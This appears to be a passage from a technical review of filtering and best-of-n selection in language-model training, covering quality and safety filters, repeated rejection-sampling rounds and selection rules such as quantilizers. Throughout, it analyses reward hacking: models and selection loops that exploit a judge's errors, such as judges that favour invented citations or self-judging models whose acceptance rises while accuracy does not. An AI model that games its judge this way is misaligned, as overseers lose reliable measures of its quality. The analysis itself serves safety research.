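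They also found an ordinary error in the judge. One reference set, OpenOrca, consists of short texts, and the classifier learned to prefer short documents. The preference disappeared only when they trained the classifier against similarly short web documents.

A larger study found that the best cutoff depends on how much computation goes into training. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from standard benchmarks, and compared keep fractions of 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent. The strictest setting was best for small training runs, and milder ones overtook it as the runs grew. The best keep fraction, in percent, roughly followed

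F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the best keep fraction by about 1.8, from around 3 percent at 10²⁰ operations to around 30 percent at 10²³. No text was repeated, so a shortage of data cannot explain the trend. The researchers think that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text. When they kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer, the best keep fraction rose much more slowly.

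The scaling curves come from models trained with at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation. The formula also implies that filtering becomes useless at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but that is too far beyond the data to be reliable. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend and found nothing clear after allowing for noise. But the formula predicts that the best fraction of data to keep is about 2 percent for their smallest training run and 7 percent for their largest, and noisy test scores could easily hide a change of that size.

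The choice of judge can matter more than the cutoff. Mizrahi and colleagues selected 10 percent of the same pool several times, each time favoring documents that resembled a different target, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Average accuracy on ten standard benchmarks was 56.0 percent without a filter, 52.3 percent when the target was code from GitHub, 55.9 percent when it was Wikipedia, and 60.9 percent when it was a set of 39 other benchmarks.

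Filtering the training data to target the ten benchmarks worked best on those benchmarks, but the improvement did not carry over to others. After longer training, the model scored 66.5 percent on the ten, compared with 64.8 percent for a model trained with a widely used general filter. On the other 39 benchmarks, it scored 44.2 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the model trained with the general filter. A developer who chose the filter using only the ten benchmarks would have missed this loss.

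### When the pool is limited

Most developers have a limited supply of raw data, so a stricter cutoff leaves them with less to train on. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a fixed pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of the tokens, and trained models of many sizes for as long as more training helped, repeating the data where necessary.

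With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on the output of any of the five filters. The researchers measured how well each model predicted three collections of cleaned, educational or synthetic text, which is the kind of writing that the filters favour. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on the output of four of the five filters.

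Much of this result probably comes from the amount of data. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens. A training run of 10 billion tokens would go through the full pool 15 times, but through the filtered data about 700 times. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after roughly four passes. The experiment has no random subsets of equal size for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of which data the filters kept from the effect of having less data.

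The case for filtering is stronger when the pool is larger. The researchers tested this with the second-strictest filter, which kept 13 percent of the tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, training without the filter became better after about one pass when the pool held 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes when it held 10 billion. They extrapolated to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens and estimated that training without that filter would become better at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a developer with a small specialised pool and plenty of computing power, and is not an argument against filtering web text at current scales.

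A developer can estimate when a cutoff will leave too few tokens. Keeping the top 10 percent of one of the pools that Mizrahi and colleagues used leaves 630 billion tokens, while they say typical production models train on over 15 trillion. Reaching 15 trillion with that selection alone would take about 24 passes. With a limit of four passes, the developer would need 3.75 trillion different tokens, or about 60 percent of the pool, however good the judge was.

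Mohri and colleagues also took extra web documents, scrambled their word order, and added up to eight times as much scrambled text as there was in the original pool. Small models got worse. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original pool alone, perhaps because scrambled text still shows which words occur together. Adding strings of random letters did little harm to the larger models.

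Even a larger model has no obvious way to set aside false text that looks like good text. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. The researchers checked a sample of web documents on four academic subjects and found that documents supporting the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one, but this was a brief check on textbook facts. The case for relaxing a filter as models grow therefore applies to scrambled pages but not to invented studies, though both are called "low quality".

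### Language models as filters for fine-tuning data

The experiments described so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns from raw text. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so it is practical to have a prompted judge read every example. In *AlpaGasus*, an influential early case, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate, from 0 to 5, the accuracy of each answer in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model. A cutoff of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples, or 17.7 percent.

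They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the selected examples and on the full set. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the models trained on the selected examples on all four test sets. GPT-4 might share ChatGPT's biases, but human raters also preferred those answers. When they compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, the model trained on the selected examples won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times.

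The researchers also trained models on 9,000 examples drawn at random, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The last two columns follow from their benchmark scores:

| Benchmark and model size | Full set | Random 9k | Selected 9k | Effect of less data | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH), 7B | 33.01 | 31.89 | 33.76 | −1.12 | +1.87 |
| Reading (DROP), 7B | 25.87 | 25.88 | 26.03 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
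| Programming (HumanEval), 7B | 11.69 | 11.59 | 12.20 | −0.10 | +0.61 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU), 7B | 40.86 | 36.93 | 38.78 | −3.93 | +1.85 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU), 13B | 47.89 | 44.98 | 46.12 | −2.91 | +1.14 |

The judge's choices beat random ones in every row, but on academic knowledge the gain recovered less than half of the points lost by using a smaller dataset, so the full set still did better. Some of the other differences are tiny. A difference of 0.61 points on HumanEval is one problem out of 164. The loss from using less data may also be partly due to less training, because the researchers kept the number of passes the same and the model therefore took far fewer training steps on the smaller sets.

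Chen and colleagues also varied the number of training examples while keeping the judge and cutoff the same. They compared random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 of the selected examples with the full 9,000, which gave the best model on all four test sets. About 6,000 were enough to match the model trained on all of Alpaca. More examples of the same quality would probably have helped further, so applying the same cutoff to a larger pool might have produced a better model.

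They tried only one other cutoff on Alpaca, 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples. The resulting model beat the one trained on the full set on two test sets but not on the other two. Lowering the cutoff from 4.5 to 4.0 added about 30,000 examples, more than half the pool, because so many answers had nearly the same score. The best size may have been somewhere between 9,000 and 39,000, but they could not have used the judge's scores to choose a set of that size.

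In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write solutions to mathematics and science problems, and had DeepSeek-V3 rate them on five criteria, including logic and factual accuracy. They ranked the solutions by total rating and trained a weaker Llama model on the top 10 percent, the top 20 percent, and so on up to the full set. They repeated this with a random order and with rankings from a judge that needs much less compute, a set of small classifiers that read the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

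The student's accuracy rose, fell, then rose again as the subsets grew. Li and colleagues suggest that the best solutions help at first, poorer ones then do harm, and the amount of data eventually makes up for that harm. If so, a moderate cutoff could be worse than either a strict one or none, and a developer who tested only two or three settings might miss the best one.

The dip may also be partly noise. Both judges generally did better than random selection, but random subsets sometimes matched or beat them in the middle of the range. The cheaper judge gives each solution a pass or fail on five criteria, so its total can take only six values. Several of the ten steps must therefore separate solutions with the same score.

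### Filters that remove harmful items

A safety filter, which removes items that a judge scores as harmful, usually discards only a small part of the pool, so it amplifies the survivors very little. If it removes 3 percent, it amplifies them by a factor of at most 1.03. The danger is that it misses harmful items or removes useful ones.

Suppose a pool of one million documents contains 10,000 harmful ones. The judge's harm scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless documents and 2.5 for harmful ones. The filter removes every document above the cutoff:

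| Cutoff | Share of pool removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents lost | Harmless lost per additional harmful one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 6,900 | 1,300 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3% | 3,100 | 22,500 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 17% | 670 | 157,000 | 56 |
| 0 | 50% | 60 | 495,000 | 560 |

Each step down in the cutoff removes about ten times as many harmless documents per additional harmful one caught as the step before. A developer who would give up 50 harmless documents to remove one more harmful one should stop at a cutoff of about 1.5. The best cutoff also depends on how common harmful documents are. If they were ten times rarer, the same cutoff would remove about ten times as many harmless documents for each harmful one caught.

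The table assumes that the judge recognises every kind of harmful document equally well. Suppose instead that 5 percent of harmful documents are of a kind it cannot recognise, such as dangerous instructions in an unfamiliar language, and that these score like harmless documents. At a cutoff of 0, the filter would then miss about 310 harmful documents instead of 60, most of them of that kind. A stricter cutoff would remove the same share of these as of harmless documents, so improving the judge's ability to recognise them would help much more.

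Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this trade-off by training models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered at different cutoffs, which removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. Because these models were too small to show real dangerous abilities, the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew related subjects such as biology.

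Stricter filters made the models worse at predicting medical text, as intended, but also somewhat worse at predicting everything else. This side effect depended heavily on whether the filter removed individual tokens or whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to biology, because a document with one medical passage may be mostly about something else. A developer who finds that a strict cutoff does too much damage to other abilities can therefore try judging smaller pieces of text before relaxing the cutoff.

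The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors had a diminishing effect. Lowering the cutoff, which removes more text, could partly compensate for a weak classifier. Useful knowledge tends to survive aggressive filtering better than medical knowledge, because much of it remains in the filtered text and a larger model can learn it from fewer examples.

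Model size affects safety filters differently from quality filters. For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as training an unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to about 30 times less. Both factors grew with model size, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues found that larger models needed quality filters less. A developer who relaxes a quality filter for a larger model therefore has no reason to relax a safety filter too.

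A filter for bad behaviour may need a different cutoff from one for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. They did not find this problem when they filtered individual tokens of medical text. Those models learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. Models trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a model can easily distinguish subjects that were in its training data from those that were not, but that it needs to have seen some toxic text to recognise toxicity. If they are right, removing every example of dishonesty from a training set could leave a model less able to recognise dishonesty, even if the judge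 made no mistakes.

The results for medicine may not hold for much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter, or from material a user supplies later.

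## Training on best-of-n picks, once and repeatedly

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own highest-scoring answers, and developers can repeat it. In each new round, the latest model answers the prompts again, the judge scores the answers, and the developer trains the model on the new picks. Unlike a filter on web text, each round changes the pool of answers that the next round selects from. If the judge overrates answers with a particular flaw, that flaw is therefore already more common when the second round begins.

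### What recent recipes keep

Many recent recipes check answers automatically instead of using an AI judge. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a model writes 192 answers to each prompt, and every answer the checker marks correct enters the training set. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) samples eight answers and keeps only the first that passes. This training did not improve the smaller of its two models. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* draws four attempts per query and ended up with about a million examples.

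With a pass-or-fail check, all passing attempts tie, so the pass rate limits amplification however large n is. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on AI agents that write weather reports, 32 percent of a small model's attempts passed and 55 percent of a larger model's did. The check alone can amplify a passing attempt by a factor of at most about 3.2 for the small model and 1.8 for the larger one.

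*Zephyrus-R1* also keeps at most two passing attempts per question, so that easy questions do not dominate. One training set in *Is it RL or Data?* had no such limit, and only 595 of its 7,961 answers came from hard prompts.

Other recipes do rely on AI judges. *CacheRL* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, had GPT-5 rate 1,527 examples and kept 673 of them with a cutoff of 3 out of 5. Adding these to an existing training set raised the validation reward from 0.432 to 0.607. But training on the selected examples alone cut the model's tool-use rate from 83 to 52 percent. The examples came from a pool that was already limited to short tasks, so a better judge would not have prevented this.

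*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains chatbots that play characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. A reward model picks the best of several replies to each prompt, which enters the training set only if it also passes a cutoff. The team rebuilds this set from recent user conversations for each new version. They also compare the length, formatting and emoji use of accepted and rejected replies to catch superficial features that drive the reward model's choices.

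### Why rounds compound

Suppose a model learned to reproduce its best-of-n picks exactly. Each of its answers would then be like the best of n answers from the original model, and the best of n new answers would be like the best of n² original ones. After k rounds with the same judge, the result would be the same as one round of best-of-n^k. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this identity in *BOND* to design a training method.

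An answer from the original model falls below percentile u of the original scores with probability u. With n = 8, the best answer falls below it only if all eight do, which has probability u^8. If the next model's answers follow that distribution, the best of eight from that model falls below u with probability (u^8)^8, or u^64. A third round under the same assumption gives u^512. The developer has then drawn 24 answers per prompt, but has selected as hard as if picking the best of 512 from the original model.

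The last two columns of the table apply this to the earlier example in which 0.5 percent of the pool has a serious fault that the judge scores highly.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | Score gain (standard deviations) | Faulty share | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 3.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 27% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 512 | 5.24 | 3.04 | 92% | −2.65 |

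True quality in that example peaks at n = 13. One round of best-of-8 stays below that n, and a second round goes far past it. A developer who planned three rounds could use only best-of-2 in each without passing the peak, which comes to best-of-8 in total.

Selection compounds when the developer keeps a fixed fraction of replies each round. Keeping the top 10 percent three rounds in a row is equivalent to keeping the top 0.1 percent once. This doesn't happen with a fixed score cutoff. If a model exactly reproduced the replies that scored 8 or more for honesty, all its new replies would pass the same cutoff and the second round would remove nothing, so the developer has to raise the cutoff to keep raising the score.

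Real models imitate their training data imperfectly, which usually weakens the effect of training on best-of-n picks. When Sessa and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-8 on news summaries, plain fine-tuning on the picks raised the judge's scores less than a method that also learned from the model's own new samples. If each round of best-of-8 worked only as well as best-of-4, three rounds would amount to best-of-64 instead of best-of-512.

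Mixing in other data also slows the compounding. Suppose half of each round's training set is human-written answers without the fault, and the model reproduces the mixture exactly. After three rounds of best-of-8, about 23 percent of its answers would be faulty instead of 92 percent, and the faulty share could never exceed half.

But a model can also learn more from the picks than how to reproduce them. A model trained on replies that cite invented studies may learn the general habit and invent studies on prompts where it never did so before, which selection alone could not cause. So n^k is a useful reference point for the selection strength, but it does not limit how common a flaw can become.

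Sessa and colleagues also tested repeated rounds. With best-of-2 or best-of-4 in each round, the judge's scores kept rising after single-round imitation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 had levelled off. This confirms that gains in score accumulate over rounds with small n, but because the comparison used the judge's own scores, it doesn't show that the summaries kept improving.

### Rising cutoffs and human ratings

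An early test of repeated selection did include human ratings. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied it to machine translation. In a Grow step, the model writes many translations of each sentence and a reward model scores them. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the latest model on the translations that score above a cutoff. The cutoff rises with each step, through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

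The Improve steps within one Grow step all use the same pool, so their cutoffs do not compound. A cutoff of 0.99 keeps the same translations whether or not the developer applied 0.7 first. The cutoffs start to compound at the second Grow step, when the improved model generates a new pool.

On German-to-English translation, the average reward, rescaled to 0–100, was 70.9 for ordinary supervised training. It was 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and 83.1 after two Grow steps with three Improve steps each. When people rated translations from 0 to 6, they scored every version of ReST above supervised training. They gave the highest ratings to a single Grow step, although the reward kept rising with more Grow steps.

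Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those of the original model. Another warning sign was that, after three Improve steps, best-of-200 achieved the highest possible reward, above that of the human reference translations. The researchers suggested updating the reward model between Grow steps with human ratings of the latest translations, but left this for future work.

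A second round of training can still improve the model. In *I2D2* (2022), a language model generated general statements, a critic trained on labelled examples removed the invalid ones, and the model trained on the rest. The accuracy of its unfiltered statements rose from 45 to 58 percent after one round and to 62 percent after a second.

### Where repeated selection ends up

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on samples chosen by a reward model maximises the expected reward. This is desirable only if the reward is accurate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) cites later work by Wei and Zhang showing that noisy or manipulated choices can leave the retraining loop systematically misaligned with what people want.

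Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyze repeated retraining in a simple statistical model. A system estimates some unknown quantities, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data that a judge accepts. The judge has its own values for those quantities and accepts data that roughly fit them. With enough accepted data in later rounds, the system's estimate converges to the judge's values, even if they are wrong. A stricter judge makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same values.

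Suppose the true value is 0, the judge's estimate is 1, and the model's estimate starts at −3. If each round of training halves the distance between the two estimates, the model's estimates run −3, −1, 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on towards 1. Its error shrinks from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows. A biased judge can therefore greatly improve a poor model but make a good one worse.

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits that started with 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10 percent of its images that a separate model rated most realistic for each digit. The smallest distance they measured between generated and real images was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images (lower is better). With judges trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

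They also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news articles. Each round kept the 12.5 percent of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Quality rose and then levelled off with selection, but barely changed without it. This was an easy case, because the judge had access to the reference summaries and the final test used the same measure.

### When the model judges its own answers

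A model that judges its own answers has no such outside information. Zhou tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and accepted or rejected each answer. It then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, so unlike in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it also learned from the rejected answers. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

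After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of test answers, up from 72 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In a longer test, acceptance remained near 90 percent for five rounds and accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou replaced the judge with a check against the correct answers, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's overestimate did not grow, so the problem came from the judge rather than the training method.

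The problem was much smaller when the model could reason in writing. It got 76 to 88 percent of answers right before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 9 to 13 percentage points. The outcome also varied by chance. With a Gemma model in both roles, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs but not in the other two.

### Refreshing the judge between rounds

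A reward model learns from answers written by an earlier version of the model it scores, and each round of training moves the new answers further from those. Updating the reward model requires collecting new labels on the current model's answers and retraining it.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with reinforcement learning instead of selection. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge compared pairs of the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter judge on these comparisons, then optimised a 410-million-parameter model against it.

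In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted from the original model. Training each new judge on labels from all rounds so far worked better than training it on only the latest labels. The gains mostly flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

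Refreshing the judge did not reliably repair a model that had already learned to exploit the old judge. When each round continued from the previous model, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* retrains from a clean checkpoint, but on answers from an already optimised model. Such answers can carry old errors into the new model, so a restart alone offers less protection.

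An updated judge can still fail, as it did with the twelfth version of Meta's chatbots. The reward model rated that version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7 percent on internal conversations. In a week-long test with real users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model during reinforcement learning, so the result does not isolate the effect of rejection sampling.

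The team now treats a large difference between the two figures as a warning and keeps the win rate below 65 percent, ideally at 60. An exact imitation of best-of-2 would win 67 percent of comparisons, so the limit allows slightly less than best-of-2 per version. Engagement, the company's goal, improved again in later versions, but a chatbot that holds people's attention is not necessarily better for them.

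A refreshed judge can also repeat the old one's errors. If the old judge labels replies that cite invented studies as good, a new judge trained on those labels will learn to do the same. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not reveal this problem because the same gold judge supplied the labels and measured the results.

Replacing the judge with a different model may not help either. After Zhou's Qwen model had trained on its own verdicts, a Llama judge also accepted more of its wrong answers (57 percent, up from 48), as did a Gemma judge (92 percent, up from 76). Zhou then trained the model against three judges from different families, counting an answer as good only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41 to 73 percent, and a larger judge not used in the training also accepted more of them.

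Making the judge work out the answer independently helped. When Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong ones, but it accepted about 1 percent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare, so it would not work directly for honesty or style.

For those qualities, the new labels have to come from people or another trusted source, and it matters which answers they cover. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) favours labelling eight answers from a model already optimised against the judge over labelling eight from the original model, because this reduces exploitation of the judge. A few labels can also give false confidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until it matched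 human labels 80 percent of the time, but on the full set of 54 it matched only 51.9 percent.

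## Selection rules that limit the damage

Best-of-n returns the item the judge ranks highest, and overrated items collect at the top of the ranking. A developer can use a small n to avoid them, but then gives up some of the benefit of a judge that is mostly right. Other rules accept a slightly lower judge score in return for some protection against overrated items. They either limit how much more likely selection can make any item to appear, or change the scores before picking the winner.

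### Choosing at random from the top fraction

The simplest rule is to rank the pool by score and pick at random from, say, the top 10 percent. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for powerful AI systems that choose their own actions and might pursue a badly specified goal too literally. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, calls such a system a quantilizer. A quantilizer might rank the actions a person would plausibly take by how well they serve its goal, then pick one at random from the top of the list. A plan to reduce cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease might rank highly, but people would almost never propose it, so the system would rarely pick it.

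Suppose each item has some amount of harm, zero or more, that the judge misses. Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth makes any item at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking from the whole pool, so the expected harm is at most ten times the pool's average. MIRI reports that Taylor proved this limit and the corresponding limit of 100 times for the top 1 percent. The same limit applies to a model trained on items above a cutoff if it learns to reproduce those items exactly, because each of its outputs is then like a random pick from them.

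*When to use quantilization*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why choosing from the top tenth gives the highest average score of any rule that guarantees expected harm stays within the limit. A rule that made some item more than ten times as common as it was before selection could exceed the limit, because all the hidden harm might lie in that item.

The guarantee depends on the hidden cost being one-sided, so that items can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If hidden effects can be large in both directions, the pool's average may look harmless only because large benefits offset large harms, and selection could keep the harms and drop the benefits. The essay concludes that in this case only copying the pool is safe. If there is a firm limit on how bad any item can be, taking the top-scoring one may be reasonable.

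A quantilizer's safety also depends on the pool it samples from. If 10 percent of a chat model's replies cite invented studies and the judge gives those replies the highest scores, every pick from the top tenth will cite an invented study. Protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If some harm requires an unlikely choice at each of three steps, limiting each choice to a tenfold increase in probability still allows the harm to become 1,000 times as likely.

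Sriraman and Block adapted the idea to language-model replies in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. The developer draws N samples and picks one at random from the N/M (rounded up) with the highest scores. With N = 100 and M = 10, the developer picks from the top ten. If N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-n. The maximum amplification never exceeds M, however large N gets.

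The table shows the rule applied to the earlier example, in which 0.5 percent of the pool has a quality of −3 but gets a top score because of a fault.

| Samples drawn | Best-of-n: faulty share | Best-of-n: average quality | Top tenth (M = 10): faulty share | Top tenth (M = 10): average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.59 | 4.9% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 39% | −0.42 | 5.0% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −2.97 | 5.0% | 0.69 |

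With 100 samples, the rule does better than best-of-n's peak of 0.59, but it needs far more samples than the 13 that best-of-n uses to reach that peak.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected reply is truly better than a random one from the pool, with ties counting half. They compare each rule with a target, which can be any better distribution of replies that the developer would like to match. Up to a constant factor, the rule's win rate falls short of the target's by at most

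E_M + M·ε + 1/N

Here ε is the judge's pairwise error, roughly the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order. Selection can make misjudged replies at most M times as common, which gives the term M·ε. The term 1/N accounts for estimating the top fraction from a finite sample.

E_M is the share of the target that a rule can't supply if it can make no reply more than M times as common as in the pool. Suppose the target consists of the best 5 percent of replies, each 20 times as common as in the pool. E_M is zero when M is 20 but rises to 0.5 when M is 10, because the rule can then supply only half of the target. A larger M therefore lets the rule supply more of the best replies, but it also exposes the developer to more of the judge's errors.

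The corresponding limit for best-of-n is

N·ε·log(1/ε) + E_(N/log(1/ε))

The structure is similar, but increasing N now both makes more of the target reachable and multiplies the judge's errors. With the top-fraction rule, M controls the errors, so N can be as large as the computing budget allows.

These limits describe the worst case, and for many real judges they guarantee nothing. The judge in the worked example misorders 34 percent of pairs, so M·ε is already above 1 at M = 3, which is more than any win rate can fall short by. The rule still did well in the table because the judge's errors were far from the worst possible. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a developer doesn't need performance to stay steady as N grows, because M needs tuning just as n does.

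### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n also draws n samples, but it picks among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. Reply i, with score s_i, wins with probability

exp(β·s_i) / Σ_j exp(β·s_j)

This formula is a softmax. When β is zero, every sample has the same chance, so there is no selection. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With β = 1 and three replies scoring 9, 8 and 5, the chances are about 72, 27 and 1 percent.

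The protection from soft selection depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer converts them to percentiles between 0 and 1, the maximum amplification approaches β/(1 − e^(−β)) as n grows, which is almost exactly β once β is above 5. Raw scores have no such ceiling. If β is 1 and one reply scores 10 points above the others, it is about 22,000 times as likely to be selected as any other reply, so soft selection on raw scores gives almost no protection against an extreme error.

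*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses the percentile version. For very large n, its upper bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal reply depends on the judge's largest error on any reply. The bound for soft best-of-n depends instead on a weighted average of the squared errors, which is never larger, but it includes an extra term, log(C)/β, where 1/C is the probability that the model writes an ideal reply in one attempt. Softening therefore makes sense when the judge is badly wrong about some replies, but has little benefit when the judge is accurate.

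Their experiment fits this. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from a safety dataset, two reward models selected among up to 256 replies, and a prompted language model rated the selected replies for harmlessness. With the weaker reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But the effect was small. The weaker model's plotted harmlessness scores span only about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the stronger one.

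Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection in their robot simulations, with 75 candidate movements per decision. They tried four values of β, and the table shows a favourable value for each kind of judge error.

| Judge error | Finished safely: best-of-75 | Finished safely: soft selection | Broke a safety rule: best-of-75 | Broke a safety rule: soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
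| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call the benefit modest, and no single β was best on both measures for every kind of error. With 600 attempts per setting, each safe-completion figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Picking a favourable β after seeing the results also makes soft selection look somewhat better than it is.

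When the judge's simulator made the arm respond too strongly or too weakly, soft selection also finished safely more often than best-of-75 did with the accurate simulator (49.8 percent). Avoiding the simulator's errors therefore can't fully explain soft selection's advantage in those two cases. The judge scores only the next few steps of movement, so even a perfectly predicted score is an imperfect guide to finishing the task, and soft selection may also help with that.

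They also tried reweighting safety and progress in the score so that the less reliable part counts for less. With a judge that assumed too strong a response, this raised safe completions under soft selection from 34 to 43 out of 50 on the hardest tasks near people. Across all the held-out tasks, it made little difference for that judge and worsened results for the judge that assumed too weak a response.

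Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ, instead of the two in soft best-of-n, n and β. For each prompt, the developer draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. An item at percentile u then becomes (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)) times as common, so the maximum amplification is μ + 1, which is also the average number of samples.

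Best-of-Poisson is efficient in that, for percentile scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to reach the same average judge score. But it doesn't correct the judge's errors, so true quality can still rise and then fall as μ grows.

### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the judge's average squared error across the pool, ε². Their measure of success is the average true quality of the selected reply. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of a target distribution by at most

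R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The quality scale runs from zero to R. C, the coverage, is how many times more common the target's replies are under the target than in the pool, on average. For a target made up of the best 5 percent of replies, C is 20. The formula applies when N is well above C.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain replies as good as the target's. The second term is the damage from the judge's errors. Best-of-n makes each reply at most N times as common, so the average squared error among the winners is at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √N·ε.

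Setting the two terms equal gives an N that grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3) and a shortfall that shrinks as ε^(2/3). The best shortfall that any rule can guarantee is about √(C·ε²), which shrinks in direct proportion to ε. If developers cut the judge's error to a tenth, the ideal rule's shortfall would also fall to a tenth, but best-of-n's would fall only to about a fifth. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of N lets best-of-n improve on the ε^(2/3) rate.

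One proposed rule reaches the ideal rate. It chooses the distribution of replies that maximises the average judge score minus β times the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is half the average, over the pool, of the squared difference between each reply's amplification and 1. The judge's average error after selection is at most ε times the square root of the average squared amplification, so penalising squared amplification limits the harm these errors can do. The rule is pessimistic in that it treats a high score as less trustworthy the further selection has to move from ordinary replies to exploit it.

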